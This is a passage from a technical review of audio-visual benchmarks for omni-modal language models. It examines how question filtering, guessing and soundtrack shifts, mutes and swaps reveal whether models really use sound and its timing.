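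The annotators wrote about 2,500 questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash then tried to answer each one using a single modality, and the researchers removed those it answered correctly with a plausible explanation, leaving about 1,500. DeepSeek-V3.1 tried to answer the rest from the text alone. If it succeeded by using general knowledge, the researchers removed the question. If the wording had given the answer away, an annotator rewrote it. A final review cut the remaining 1,103 questions to 1,000.

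Each question also comes with the reasoning needed to answer it, in 5.7 steps on average. Each step uses either vision or sound and records the evidence and the conclusion drawn from it. For example, one question is about where a poster hangs relative to the person who deployed a certain item in a game. The steps are to find the poster in the picture, hear who says they deployed the item, and compare the two positions in the picture. About 54% of all steps rely on vision and 46% on sound.

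These steps show where a model goes wrong, which Daily-Omni's bare answers don't, but they don't record when the evidence occurs. Timing is also a smaller part of this benchmark, since only one of the 13 question types is about the order of events. The others include counting, spatial reasoning, sentiment, and background and music. The annotators excluded events that last only an instant, so the benchmark can't test fine alignment.

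The wording rules and filters seem to have worked. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 27.6% from the text alone, which is close to chance, though partly because it had done the filtering. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which had not done the filtering, scored 31.8% on silent video, while vision models scored up to 57% on Daily-Omni. Ten people, two of them trained in music, scored 82.7%.

Models still score much higher when they can choose from four options. When *OmniVideoBench* removed the options and had models write their own answers, Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 41.5% to 27.1% and Qwen2.5-Omni from 29.3% to 17.3%.

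### Longer videos

*LVOmniBench* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to videos of 10 to 90 minutes. Human annotators wrote its 1,014 questions about 275 videos averaging 34 minutes. They avoided mentioning times, so a model has to find the relevant moment itself. A Gemini model attempted each question from the video, the sound and the text separately, and annotators rewrote or deleted those it could answer effectively from just one.

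Even so, Gemini 3 Flash scored 46.2% on silent video and 59.0% with sound. Filtering can only remove the shortcuts that the filtering model finds, and a later or stronger model may find others. *OmniVideoBench* may have the same problem because it was filtered with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The best models of 2026 have no published scores on it without sound.

The open models barely used the soundtrack. Qwen3-Omni scored 35.8% on LVOmniBench with sound and video, while Qwen3-VL, a vision model of the same size, scored 36.3% with video only. Both received at most 768 frames, about one every 2.7 seconds for an average video, so many short events would fall between frames.

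### Scores in autumn 2026

The newest results for all three benchmarks are in Qwen Team's *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), published in September.

| | Daily-Omni | OmniVideoBench | LVOmniBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | 85.1% | 63.4% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84.0% | 65.2% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 85.1% | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| Seed 2.0 Lite | 81.4% | 58.5% | not tested |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 79.6% | 62.2% | not tested |
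| Humans | not tested | 82.7% | not tested |

The highest published score on Daily-Omni is slightly above these. AGIBOT (2026), a Chinese robotics company, announced in July that its WITA-Omni Preview had scored 85.21%, about one question more than 85.1%. The benchmark has 1,197 questions, so the margin of error on a score near 85% is about two points either way, and the top models are effectively tied. In April, Qwen Team had reported 84.6% for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, half a point below its September figure for the same model.

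Daily-Omni no longer separates the strongest models. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash scored no higher than its predecessor on it, but about ten points higher on each of the other two benchmarks. Scores may have stalled near 85% because some of the remaining questions have wrong or ambiguous answers, but this is hard to tell without a human score.

Small models also do well on Daily-Omni and badly elsewhere. *TLive-Omni* (2026) presents a model for shopping livestreams whose nine-billion-parameter version scored 80.5% on Daily-Omni but 43.2% on OmniVideoBench. Scores from different papers are hard to compare, though. *TLive-Omni* lists another small model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, at 41.1% on OmniVideoBench, whereas Xu and colleagues measured 27.8%, barely above chance. Both papers report about 80% for it on Daily-Omni, so the gap on OmniVideoBench probably comes from how each handled long videos.

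A high Daily-Omni score doesn't mean that a model tracks which sounds and pictures go together. Xu and colleagues took 81 of the 100 videos in their swap test from Daily-Omni. Qwen3-Omni scored 74.9% on the benchmark but followed the swaps through all four versions of a question only 13% of the time. The swap test is much stricter, since one mistake in four counts as failure. Still, timing training nearly doubled the swap score compared with ordinary training on the same data, but added only three points on Daily-Omni.

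On the two harder benchmarks, models usually score higher when they can search the video. *Qwen3.8-Omni* compares a model given the whole video at once with the same model working as an agent that requests and checks particular stretches of sound and video. As an agent, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash rose from 63.4% to 67.8% on OmniVideoBench, while using 46% fewer tokens, and from 63.3% to 73.6% on LVOmniBench. Gemini 3.8 Flash rose to 70.1% on OmniVideoBench, about 13 points below the human score, and stayed at 70.7% on LVOmniBench. For the Qwen model at least, many errors on long videos seem to come from missing the relevant stretch rather than from misjudging what happens at the same time within it.

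## How many questions can be answered from one modality?

A benchmark score is evidence of temporal alignment only if a model needs both the sound and the pictures to achieve it. AVQA seems to fail that condition badly. Radevski and colleagues found that the soundtrack made almost no difference to models' scores on AVQA, and they conclude that the pictures alone are enough to answer most of the questions.

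A model can also score the same with and without sound because it doesn't use its audio input, even on a benchmark where every answer depends on the sound. Video-LLaMA-2's scores on DAVE are an example. The silent score is therefore evidence that the questions can be answered without sound only if it is well above chance.

*Do Modern Video-LLMs Need to Listen?* (2025) reports a similar result for a model whose training data included AVQA. After the researchers filtered the test questions, adding sound raised the model's AVQA score by only 1.4 points. On MUSIC-AVQA, where a single frame was enough to answer 45% of the questions, adding sound did not raise the score. But the researchers chose an audio encoder suited to speech, so the model may have processed music and everyday noises poorly.

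### Sixteen tries without sound

In *Boosting Omni-Modal Language Models*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese AI company StepFun tried to rid existing benchmarks of questions that can be answered without sound. They gave the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-Thinking 16,968 questions from nine benchmarks, with the pictures but not the sound. The model received two frames per second, up to 120 frames, and answered each question 16 times, with settings that let its answers vary. The researchers removed every question it answered correctly at least once and published the remaining 8,551 in May 2026 as OmniClean.

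Seven of the nine benchmarks went through this filter. Besides Daily-Omni and OmniVideoBench, they are WorldSense (real-world videos), IntentBench (people's intentions and emotions), Video-Holmes (suspense films), OmniBench (still images with sound) and UNO-Bench (a mix of tasks). The table gives scores on all the questions and on those left after filtering, for an omni-modal model with sound and for the filtering model, which had no sound.

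| | Questions | Kept | Qwen3-Omni-Thinking, all | Qwen3-Omni-Thinking, kept | Silent Qwen3-VL-Thinking, all | Silent Qwen3-VL-Thinking, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily-Omni | 1,197 | 237 | 70.7% | 42.6% | 54.6% | 1.8% |
| WorldSense | 3,172 | 875 | 51.3% | 27.7% | 40.6% | 1.9% |
| OmniVideoBench | 1,000 | 318 | 39.0% | 31.3% | 29.3% | 2.1% |
| OmniBench | 1,142 | 417 | 54.9% | 32.2% | 35.7% | 3.2% |
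| UNO-Bench | 1,000 | 228 | 52.2% | 37.6% | 32.3% | 4.2% |
| IntentBench | 2,689 | 660 | 65.4% | 36.4% | 57.4% | 20.2% |
| Video-Holmes | 1,837 | 885 | 53.6% | 46.3% | 44.7% | 33.0% |

The filter kept 3,620 of the 12,037 questions in seven benchmarks, or 30%. The total of 8,551 also includes 4,931 questions from two benchmarks that the researchers kept whole. AV-Odyssey, with 4,555 questions, has sound clips among its answer options, which a vision model can't process. The other 376 are CG-AV-Counting questions about counting things in long videos, a set the researchers thought was too small to filter.

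An average over all of OmniClean's questions therefore mostly reflects the unfiltered ones. The StepFun team instead uses the average of the nine benchmark scores as its main summary, so AV-Odyssey has no more weight than any other benchmark.

### What the filter removes besides shortcuts

Questions in Daily-Omni, WorldSense and OmniVideoBench have four options. A model that guesses afresh on each try is wrong 16 times in a row with probability $0.75^{16}$, or about 1%. The chance that it is right at least once is

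$$1 - 0.75^{16} \approx 0.99.$$

Even if the pictures didn't help answer any question in a benchmark, the rule would remove about 99% of the questions. A question has at least a 50% chance of being kept only if the model picks the right answer on fewer than about 4% of its tries.

A model with no idea of the answer would nearly always have guessed it correctly at some point, so the 237 questions left in Daily-Omni are mostly ones on which the model kept choosing a wrong option. Qwen3-VL-Instruct, a sibling model that played no part in the filtering, scored 53.6% without sound on all the Daily-Omni questions but 1.1% on those left, where guessing would have given it 25%. Something in the pictures or the wording must lead both models to the same wrong options.

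Some of these questions probably test listening very well. Suppose a dog on screen has its mouth open while the soundtrack contains only a car alarm. A model without the audio may well answer "barking" 16 times, and only a model that uses the audio will get it right.

But a question with a wrong answer key also survives the filter, because a model that always picks the correct option never matches the key. If 3% of Daily-Omni's keys were wrong, that would be 36 questions. If all 36 survived the filter, they would make up 15% of the remaining questions.

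The filtering model's own score on Daily-Omni fell from 54.6% to 1.8% because of how the questions were selected, so the drop is not evidence about the questions themselves. The researchers describe OmniClean as reducing visual shortcuts under one fixed procedure, and they don't claim that the remaining questions are impossible to answer without sound.

Two rows of the table don't fit the procedure, however. On questions it had supposedly got wrong 16 times, the filtering model still scored 20.2% for IntentBench and 33.0% for Video-Holmes. If a model has a chance $p$ of answering a question correctly on each try, the chance that it fails 16 times and then succeeds is $p(1-p)^{16}$, which is never more than 2.2%. On a fresh run, the model should therefore on average get at most about 60 of the surviving IntentBench questions right, and at most about 41 for Video-Holmes (2.2% of the original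 1,837). The reported scores imply about 134 and 292 correct answers.

The StepFun team attributes the non-zero scores to the scoring runs being separate from the filtering runs, but ordinary variation between runs can't produce numbers this large. The two runs must have differed in some other way, perhaps in the prompt or in how the software read the answers. The filtered versions of these two benchmarks probably still contain many questions that a vision model can answer.

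### What the omni-modal model's lower scores mean

Qwen3-Omni-Thinking's score on Daily-Omni falls from 70.7% to 42.6% after filtering, but this drop overstates how much of the score came from visual shortcuts. The filter removes easy questions of every kind, including those the model would have answered by listening, so the score would fall even if the model had never used a shortcut.

The usual chance level of 25% is also the wrong baseline for the 42.6%. Qwen3-Omni and Qwen3-VL come from the same developer and probably tend to choose the same wrong answers, so without sound Qwen3-Omni would probably score well below 25% on the surviving questions. If so, 42.6% is fairly good evidence that it uses the sound. The 27.7% on WorldSense looks like guessing but may also reflect some use of the sound. Testing the same omni-modal model on the surviving questions with the sound turned off would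 provide the baseline needed to settle this.

The filtered benchmarks are also too small to rank similar models. On the full Daily-Omni, Qwen3-Omni-Instruct beat the older and smaller Qwen2.5-Omni by 57.7% to 51.5%. On the 237 questions left after filtering, Qwen3-Omni-Instruct scored 31.2% and Qwen2.5-Omni 31.8%. With so few questions, each score has a margin of error of about six points either way, so it is unclear whether the lead on the full benchmark came from visual shortcuts.

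The researchers found that filtered scores on most of the benchmarks correlate less strongly with a model's separate skill at vision than the original scores did. For the same reason, little follows from this finding. They calculated the correlations from four models, all from the Qwen family.

### A stricter rule finds far fewer

Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *EvaOmni*, ran a similar check on three older benchmarks before building their own, and got much lower figures. They tested the questions with text only, with text and sound, and with text and silent video. Two models each attempted every question twice under each condition, and a question counted as answerable only if all four attempts were right.

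| | Text only | Sound only | Video only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily-Omni | 28.4% | 25.6% | 29.4% |
| WorldSense | 14.4% | 14.2% | 15.7% |

On OmniVideoBench, the figures were 16.0% from the text and 8.2% from the sound.

The StepFun filter removed 72% of WorldSense questions as answerable from silent video, while the other team found that 16% were. Most of the difference comes from the rule each team used to decide whether a question was answerable. If a model gets a question right on 80% of its tries, the StepFun filter will almost certainly remove it. The other team's stricter rule requires four correct answers in a row, and the model has only a 41% chance of achieving that. The stricter rule also misses any question that only the better of the two models can answer.

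The models also differed. StepFun used a "thinking" model, which reasons at length before it answers, while Hu and colleagues used the quicker Instruct versions of Qwen3-VL and Qwen3-Omni for the silent video.

Luck can inflate even the strict figures. Running a model twice doesn't rule out a lucky guess if the model repeats the same guess. Two models that each guess this way will both be right on one question in 16, so luck could account for up to six percentage points of the 14.4% for WorldSense's text.

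The three columns also overlap to an unknown degree, because a question that a model can answer from its wording alone may be counted in all of them. The share of WorldSense questions counted in at least one column could be anywhere from 15.7% to 44.3%. Hu and colleagues warn that their rates are not the proportion of flawed questions and depend on the models they tested.

Some questions in WorldSense and OmniVideoBench allow shortcuts. One WorldSense question is about the time the swimmer David Popovici recorded at an earlier world championship, which a model may already know. Another is about which side of a woman a metal roller door is on, which has nothing to do with the sound. One OmniVideoBench question is about why a video evokes peace and prosperity, and the right option is the one that mentions both the song and the visuals. Question writers can create such a clue by accident when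 they want every answer to need both modalities.

Some questions about timing can also be answered without both sound and vision. One in Daily-Omni is about which sound occurred while two police officers practised at an indoor shooting range, and the answer is sustained gunfire. It is written as a co-occurrence question, but a model can answer it without seeing or hearing anything. Another is about which event comes first in the video. The right option describes a caption on the opening frames, so silent video is enough.

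Text-only scores also rise as models improve. In this audit, Gemini 3.1 Pro was given only the questions and answer options, and it answered 45.1% of Daily-Omni questions correctly in two consecutive attempts at each. GPT-4o scored 36.3% in the benchmark's original text-only tests, which required only one correct attempt per question.

In EvaOmni, the same audit found that only 1.8% of questions could be answered from the text alone and 1.0% from the sound alone. Selection also partly explains these low figures. Before the audit, the team used Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-Omni-Instruct to find questions with shortcuts, which annotators then revised. The audit used both of these models too.

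### What a fair estimate would need

One improvement is to correct for guessing instead of trying to exclude it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AVI-Bench*, use a simple formula to compare tasks with different chance levels:

$$\tilde{m} = \frac{m - c}{100 - c} \times 100$$

Here $m$ is the accuracy in percent and $c$ is the chance level. With four options, an accuracy of 25% becomes 0 and 100% stays at 100. For a model given the pictures but no sound, the result estimates the share of questions it can answer without guessing, assuming it guesses evenly on the rest.

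Applying this to a single silent attempt requires no new experiments. The StepFun filtering model's scores are in its table, and *OmniReasoning* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports silent scores for Qwen3.5-Plus, a stronger model from February 2026.

| Method | Daily-Omni | WorldSense |
|---|---|---|
| Right at least once in 16 silent tries (Qwen3-VL-Thinking) | 80% | 72% |
| One silent try, corrected for guessing (Qwen3-VL-Thinking) | 39% | 21% |
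| One silent try, corrected for guessing (Qwen3.5-Plus) | 58% | 44% |
| Right in all four silent tries (two Instruct models) | 29% | 16% |

The 39% is probably a little low. The formula treats every wrong answer as an unlucky guess, including those on the 237 questions that Qwen3-VL-Thinking got wrong 16 times. If the pictures misled the model on those questions, it wasn't guessing, and the estimate rises to about 46%. Either way, the model could probably answer only about half of the 960 questions that the filter removed from Daily-Omni, and perhaps a third of those removed from WorldSense.

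The share of questions answerable from one modality also depends heavily on the model tested, so any estimate can go out of date as models improve. Without sound and before the correction, Qwen3.5-Plus scored 68.8% on Daily-Omni, slightly more than Gemini 2.0 Flash scored with sound, and 44.9% on OmniVideoBench. After the correction, the share of answerable questions on OmniVideoBench is 27% for Qwen3.5-Plus, compared with 6% for Qwen3-VL-Thinking. The benchmark's builders had screened it with Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the newer model can use shortcuts that the older one missed.

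Lin and colleagues compare these scores, obtained without sound, with those of Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, which also had the sound. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored 15.8 points higher on Daily-Omni, 8.9 on OmniVideoBench and 4.9 on WorldSense. The two models may differ in more than access to sound, so this isn't a proper ablation. If the vision model reasons better, the comparison understates what the sound adds.

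The StepFun team recorded how many of the 16 tries were right for each question, so it could use that data to improve its filter by removing only the questions that the model got right at least nine times. A model guessing at random would get that many right on under 1% of questions, compared with the 99% of questions on which it would meet the current filter's threshold. A model that is right on 80% of its tries would still get at least nine right about 99% of the time. Shuffling the options between tries, much as Yang and colleagues did for AVUT, would also help.

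A fair estimate would also require testing strong models from several developers and counting each question once if it can be answered from the text, the sound or the pictures alone. The models used to filter out questions shouldn't also be used to show how hard the remaining ones are.

Testing people on silent video, as AV-SpeakerBench does, is also a useful check because their answers don't depend on the quirks of any model family.

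### Needing both modalities without needing their timing

Even a perfect filter for single-modality questions could leave questions that need both sound and picture but don't depend on when things happen. Lin and colleagues built their own benchmark, OmniReasoningBench, from questions that combine facts from the two. One asks for the number of years between a mother's birth and the date engraved inside a ring. The model must hear her age, see the date on a calendar, work out when she was born and read the engraving. But the answer would be the same if an editor moved the sentence about her age to a different point in the video.

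They also used a more careful test than an ordinary ablation. They tested each model on the sound alone and on the pictures alone, and counted a question as correct if either attempt was right. They then compared this combined score with the model's score when it had both inputs. On 750 questions, three models scored 9.9 to 26.7 points higher with both. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus got 212 questions right only when it had both inputs, but with both it also missed 77 that it had answered correctly from one.

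The gain was smaller for multiple-choice questions (10.4 points for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus) than for questions without options (25.6 points). Luck probably explains some of the multiple-choice gain, because a model that guesses gets two chances at each question in the combined score.

The result is good evidence that most models need both sound and pictures for these questions. However, the software that generates the questions keeps one only if a model answers it correctly with both inputs and fails with the text, the sound or the pictures alone. This screening creates part of the gap between joint and separate scores, at least for models similar to the one used to screen.

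*EvaOmni* gives another example of a large drop that is hard to attribute to timing. The open model MiMo-V2.5, which was not used to screen the questions, scored 56.8% with sound and pictures, 30.0% with sound alone and 26.8% with pictures alone. These scores cover all 1,027 questions, of which 165 are about matching content between the two streams at a given moment and 31 are about order, overlap or duration. Another 127 are about why something happened and 87 are about emotions. A model can often answer those by combining a tone of voice with a facial expression, or a remark with its result, without placing either very precisely in time.

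An ablation also can't show which modality a model relies on when it has both. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) points out that sound and picture are correlated in natural recordings, so a model isn't penalized for using the wrong one. If the question is whether there is a cello sound and a cellist is playing in view, looking gives the same answer as listening. Muting the video shows only whether the model can answer without the sound.

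Removing a modality can also lower the score for reasons unrelated to the questions. A model may notice that something is missing and decline to answer, which scores zero, whereas a guess would be right a quarter of the time. The ablation would then overstate how much the questions depend on the missing modality. Such refusals are plausible. When the StepFun team generated reasoning examples for training, it had to discard some in which its model stated that it could not hear or see the evidence.

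On Daily-Omni's questions about which events coincide, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 36 points lower without sound. This result looks the most like success, but it is also the hardest to interpret, because a model could show the same drop without aligning sound and vision in time. It might hear a slam at second 12 and check the pictures at second 12, or it might hear a slam at some point and pick whichever of the four options mentions a door.

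## Do answers change when the sound is shifted, muted or swapped?

Moving a door slam to another point in the soundtrack should change a model's answer if the model compares when sounds and visual events occur, but not if it just picks the option that mentions a door.

Testing on ordinary video doesn't show whether a model uses the soundtrack or guesses the sound from the picture, because the sounds are so predictable. When a skateboarder falls onto concrete, there is nearly always a thud at the moment of impact. A model that sees the fall and reports a heavy thud will be right almost every time, even if it ignores the soundtrack. Adding more ordinary clips to a benchmark doesn't help, because their sounds are just as predictable.

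*When Vision Speaks for Sound* (May 2026), by a team mostly from the University of California, Davis, compares audio-visual models to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioner. In one example, the team used an interface that passed GPT-5.5 a video's frames but not its sound. They asked it about a clip whose soundtrack ran 2.39 seconds late, and it answered that the impact sound lined up with the fall and that any lag was probably under about 0.2 seconds.

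### Three edits to clips of accidents

The team's test, THUD, uses clips from Oops, a collection of online videos in which people slip, crash on skis or break things by accident. The pictures create a strong expectation of a particular sound. The team left the pictures alone and edited the soundtrack in one of three ways:

- **Shift.** They moved the soundtrack about two seconds earlier or later.
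- **Mute.** They replaced the soundtrack with silence.
- **Swap.** They replaced it with the soundtrack of another video. They discarded swaps that were obviously unrelated to the picture, or too close to the original sound.

Each clip needed an event that a viewer could both see and hear at a definite moment. Gemini proposed the event and gave one time for the picture and one for the sound. GPT and Claude then looked for the same event in a series of timestamped frames. To pass, a clip needed the three models' visual times to be within 0.8 seconds of each other, or the stretches of video they chose to overlap. A person also had to place the sound within 0.5 seconds of Gemini's time for it. People reviewed the clips that failed and corrected or dropped them. The team also dropped clips in which music or speech drowned out the event.

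These tolerances are loose enough that an original whose sound was already half a second off could pass, but that matters little here because the shifts are about two seconds. The label "early" or "late" also comes from the edit itself, so a small error in the event times can't make it wrong.

For shifted clips, the models answered the prompt described earlier about synchronisation and the offset. They had to describe the audio in muted clips, and both the visuals and the audio in swapped clips. They got no hint that the clips had been edited. GPT-5.4 then sorted their answers into labels such as "in sync", "delayed" and "muted".

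### Scores on original and edited clips

The team gave each model both the original and the edited clips. Paired scoring is essential because a model can get a perfect score on either set alone by always giving the same answer.

| | Original timing | Shifted | Original sound | Muted | Original pairing | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.9% | 46.5% | 100% | 13.4% | 93.6% | 18.3% |
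| Qwen3-Omni | 100% | 1.4% | 95.1% | 0% | 75.4% | 37.3% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 83.8% | 13.7% | 100% | 19.0% | 95.8% | 4.9% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.9% | 9.9% | 99.3% | 2.1% | 89.4% | 15.3% |
| Ming-flash-omni 2.0 | 54.2% | 20.1% | 95.7% | 54.9% | 90.1% | 15.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 35.9% | 26.8% | 66.2% | 4.2% | 88.7% | 19.9% |

The percentages fit a set of 142 videos, each with one early and one late version. If that is right, Qwen3-Omni got all 142 originals right and 4 of the 284 shifted clips. Its scores of 100% and 1.4% average 50.7%, and a model that always answered "in sync" would average 50%. Qwen3-Omni's perfect score on the originals is therefore no evidence that it can judge timing.

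Qwen3-Omni scores 34.3% on all the clips combined, because two thirds of them are shifted. The same behaviour can therefore score 100%, 51% or 34%, depending on the mix of clips.

The team summarises each model by its average drop from the original to the edited clips, which is a less useful figure. Nemotron has the smallest drop, 46.6 points, partly because it did so badly on the originals.

### Which models noticed the shift

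Gemini 3.1 Pro also averages 50.7% on timing, but it called 45% of the original clips out of sync, so it wasn't giving a default answer. To tell whether it noticed the shifts, we would need to compare its average with a better baseline than 50%.

The shifted scores seem to require the right direction as well as noticing the offset. MiniCPM-o missed roughly three quarters of the offsets, so it noticed about 25%, but its score is only 13.7%. Suppose a model ignores the soundtrack, says "in sync" with probability $p$, and otherwise guesses between "early" and "late". It will be right on a share $p$ of the originals and $(1-p)/2$ of the shifted clips, so its average will be

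$$\frac{1}{2}\left(p + \frac{1-p}{2}\right) = \frac{1+p}{4}.$$

This ranges from 25% for a model that never answers "in sync" to 50% for one that always does. Each model's score on the originals gives its $p$.

| | Average on timing | Expected if it ignored the sound |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.7% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 50.7% | 50.0% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 48.8% | 46.0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 41.9% | 43.5% |
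| Ming-flash-omni 2.0 | 37.2% | 38.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 31.4% | 34.0% |

Only Gemini did clearly better than a baseline that ignores the sound. MiniCPM-o scored about three points above the baseline, which could be chance. The other four models were within three points of the baseline, and three of them were below it. Nemotron labeled 64% of the original clips out of sync but fewer than half of the shifted ones.

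The team reports that when models noticed an offset between sound and video, they got its direction wrong about half the time, as they would by guessing. Gemini seems to be an exception. It gave the right direction on 46.5% of shifted clips and the wrong one on about 20%, so it was right about 70% of the time when it reported an offset.

The team repeated the test on VGGSoundSync, a separate set of clips, with shifts of different sizes. Gemini did better on large shifts than on small ones, as a model that compares sound and video should. Qwen3-Omni and MiniCPM-o did badly at every size, even on shifts that should be easy to detect.

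### Silence and borrowed soundtracks

The muted clips are the simplest test because models don't need to judge timing or hear fine detail. Five of the six models described sounds in more than 80% of them, and Qwen3-Omni never recognised silence. The sixth, Ming-flash-omni, was correct on 54.9%. The models rarely called an audible clip silent.

The prompt may be part of the problem, because "Describe the audio you hear in this video" assumes the video has sound. Models also accepted false premises on DAVE, where they named an action for a sound that wasn't there. Asking directly whether the clip has any sound might get better answers. But a model that used the soundtrack properly would have nothing to describe, so the sounds that models invent must come from the pictures or from general expectations.

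Results on the swapped clips are harder to interpret. The prompt doesn't mention matching, so a model gets credit only if it points out the mismatch unprompted. A model that correctly reports a man falling off a skateboard and a crowd cheering at a sports match, but doesn't say that they don't fit, would fail, because GPT-5.4 was instructed to label unclear answers as "synced". The low scores therefore probably overstate how often models replaced the real sound with an expected one. Qwen3-Omni had the highest score, 37.3%, but it also failed to accept about a quarter of the genuine pairs.

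*AVID* (2026) applies similar edits to much longer videos, with 39,400 planted conflicts in 11,200 videos that average almost four minutes. Models have to find and classify the conflicts. In Zhang and colleagues' *AVTRACE*, the synchronisation question is one of several tasks on locating events in time.

### Moving the cue onto another action

A model might use timing without being able to report that the sound and video are out of sync. Jeong and colleagues' November 2026 probe on DAVE avoids this problem because the model only has to name an action. They moved the whole soundtrack 4, 8 or 16 seconds earlier or later and filled the gap with silence. The video, question and options stayed the same, but the right answer changed.

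In the kitchen clip, the siren sounds from second 10 to second 15, while the person rinses a cup. If the soundtrack moves four seconds later, the siren sounds from second 14 to second 19, mostly while the person wipes the counter, so "wiping the counter" becomes the right answer. Jeong and colleagues kept a question only if at least 70% of the moved stretch of sound overlapped the new action and at most 30% overlapped the old one. Here the figures are 80% and 20%, so the question would qualify.

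Across the three shift sizes, OmniVinci gave the old answer in 34% to 38% of cases and the new one in 23% to 29%, but the results differ a good deal by direction.

| Soundtrack moved | Questions | New answer | Old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 seconds earlier | 580 | 24.8% | 37.6% |
| 8 seconds earlier | 852 | 19.5% | 41.7% |
| 4 seconds earlier | 329 | 16.1% | 39.8% |
| 4 seconds later | 274 | 30.7% | 30.7% |
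| 8 seconds later | 605 | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| 16 seconds later | 358 | 36.9% | 29.1% |

OmniVinci chose the old answer more often than the new one only in clips where the sound was shifted earlier. When the sound was shifted later, it chose the two answers equally often at 4 and 8 seconds, and the new one more often at 16 seconds.

### Could a preference for long actions explain it?

The old answer has an advantage unrelated to sound, because DAVE adds sounds only during longer actions. Jeong and colleagues found that the right action is the longest of the four in 52.5% of the questions. Always choosing the longest action would therefore beat the 44.3% that OmniVinci scored with the original soundtrack. Without sound, OmniVinci scored 41.6%.

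After the shift, OmniVinci gave the old answer in 34% to 38% of cases, less often than it chose the same kind of answer from silent video. It can therefore choose the old action without information about the original timing, and it had none because it received only the shifted version.

The rate of new answers is more informative. In the silent test, OmniVinci chose one of the three wrong actions, or "none of the above", 58.4% of the time, so each wrong action got at most 19.5% on average. After the shift, the new action got 23% to 29%, which is 3 to 10 points higher. This suggests that the sound pulled the model weakly towards the new action. The comparison is rough, because the 70% rule favours fairly long new actions, which the model might choose more often even without sound. Running the silent video on exactly the questions in the probe would settle this.

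Length alone doesn't explain why direction matters, though, because it should favour the old action whichever way the soundtrack moves. OmniVinci may also be biased towards actions that come later in the clip. This would make it less likely to choose the new answer when the sound moves earlier, since that answer is an earlier action, and more likely to choose it when the sound moves later.

The eight-second figures fit this idea. The old answer led by 22 points when the sound moved earlier but had no lead when it moved later, which is what an 11-point lean towards the old action and an 11-point lean towards the later one would produce. The four-second figures split in almost the same way. At 16 seconds, the lean towards later actions would still be about 10 points, but the lean towards the old answer would be only 2 or 3. This explanation is only a guess, because it assumes that the clips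 are similar in both directions, and Jeong and colleagues warn that they aren't.

The shift also moved the kitchen's own sounds, so the siren still sounds over the running water. A model could link the siren to the water, match the water to the rinsing by meaning, and give the old answer without comparing any times. Keeping the original soundtrack in place and adding the siren over a different action would remove this clue.

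Some questions may also have lost their cue, because Jeong and colleagues worked out the new answers from the timing of the action, not the sound. If the kitchen soundtrack moves eight seconds later, the question still qualifies even though the siren starts at second 19, one second before the clip ends.

### Four objections

**The edits leave traces.** Cutting and padding a soundtrack could confuse a model or reveal that the sound was edited, and there is some evidence that models do pick up on the edits. In AV-SyncBench, Zhou and colleagues tested an embedding model called CAV-MAE. It scored 0.506, no better than guessing, when the whole soundtrack moved. When only one or two stretches of two seconds moved, it scored 0.768, and even the smallest movements, of 30 to 70 milliseconds, gave 0.666. It was probably detecting the joins rather than the timing. Such traces raise scores, so they can't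 explain why models fail to notice a shift.

Xu and colleagues have the best control for the opposite worry, that the edits themselves make clips harder. In their swap test, the question is which scene is visible during a spoken phrase. The test uses four short stretches of each video, each with its own phrase and scene. They swapped the first stretch with the third and the second with the fourth, in the sound, the picture or both. Swapping both cuts the clip in the same places as swapping one, but keeps each phrase with its scene, so the right answer stays the same.

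| | Original | Both exchanged | Sound exchanged | Picture exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 85.8% | 81.0% | 71.8% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 76.5% | 71.0% | 47.3% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 58.5% | 50.3% | 33.3% | 21.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 52.0% | 43.8% | 31.3% | 17.0% |

Exchanging both the sound and the picture lowered Qwen3-Omni's score by 5.5 points. Exchanging only the sound lowered it by 29 points, and exchanging only the picture lowered it by 46, so most of the loss in those two cases comes from the changed pairing of sound and picture.

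When the picture changed, two of the models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so they must have favored a wrong scene, most likely the original one. The explanation for DAVE fits less easily here because the stretches within a video were equally long. Matching by meaning fits more easily, since someone who says "heart failure" is often talking about the heart on screen.

Swapping the picture may be the hardest case because the new scene lasts only as long as the swapped segment, which was five seconds in one two-minute clip. The original scene may well continue before and after it, in which case a model that is a few seconds off would use the original scene and answer incorrectly. Moving the sound instead leaves the pictures around the phrase unchanged, so the same error does less harm.

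The failures may only be default answers, with a model detecting the offset but still answering "in sync". THUD can't rule this out, and its scoring adds to the problem. GPT-5.4 also counted unclear answers as "in sync", which raises scores on the original clips and lowers them on the edited ones.

Xu and colleagues took 176 clips of people talking and made four versions of each, two in sync, one with the sound two seconds early and one with it two seconds late. Qwen3-Omni answered "in sync" for 97.3% of the versions, and its average accuracy across the synced and shifted versions was 49.4%. They then compared how much probability the model gave to "out of sync" relative to "in sync" across the versions of each clip. A model that detected the offset but usually answered "in sync" anyway should still give "out of sync" a little more weight on the shifted versions. Qwen3-Omni ranked the versions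 correctly 51.1% of the time, with a margin of error of about four points, so there was no sign that it had detected the offset.

A model that assumes video is normal will usually be right, since most viewers never see a fall with a soundtrack from another video. The assumption is a reasonable habit, but not a sound basis for answering a direct question about timing. Unnatural clips also don't fully explain the default answer, because Qwen3-Omni gave the same answer on the talking clips, which are ordinary footage.

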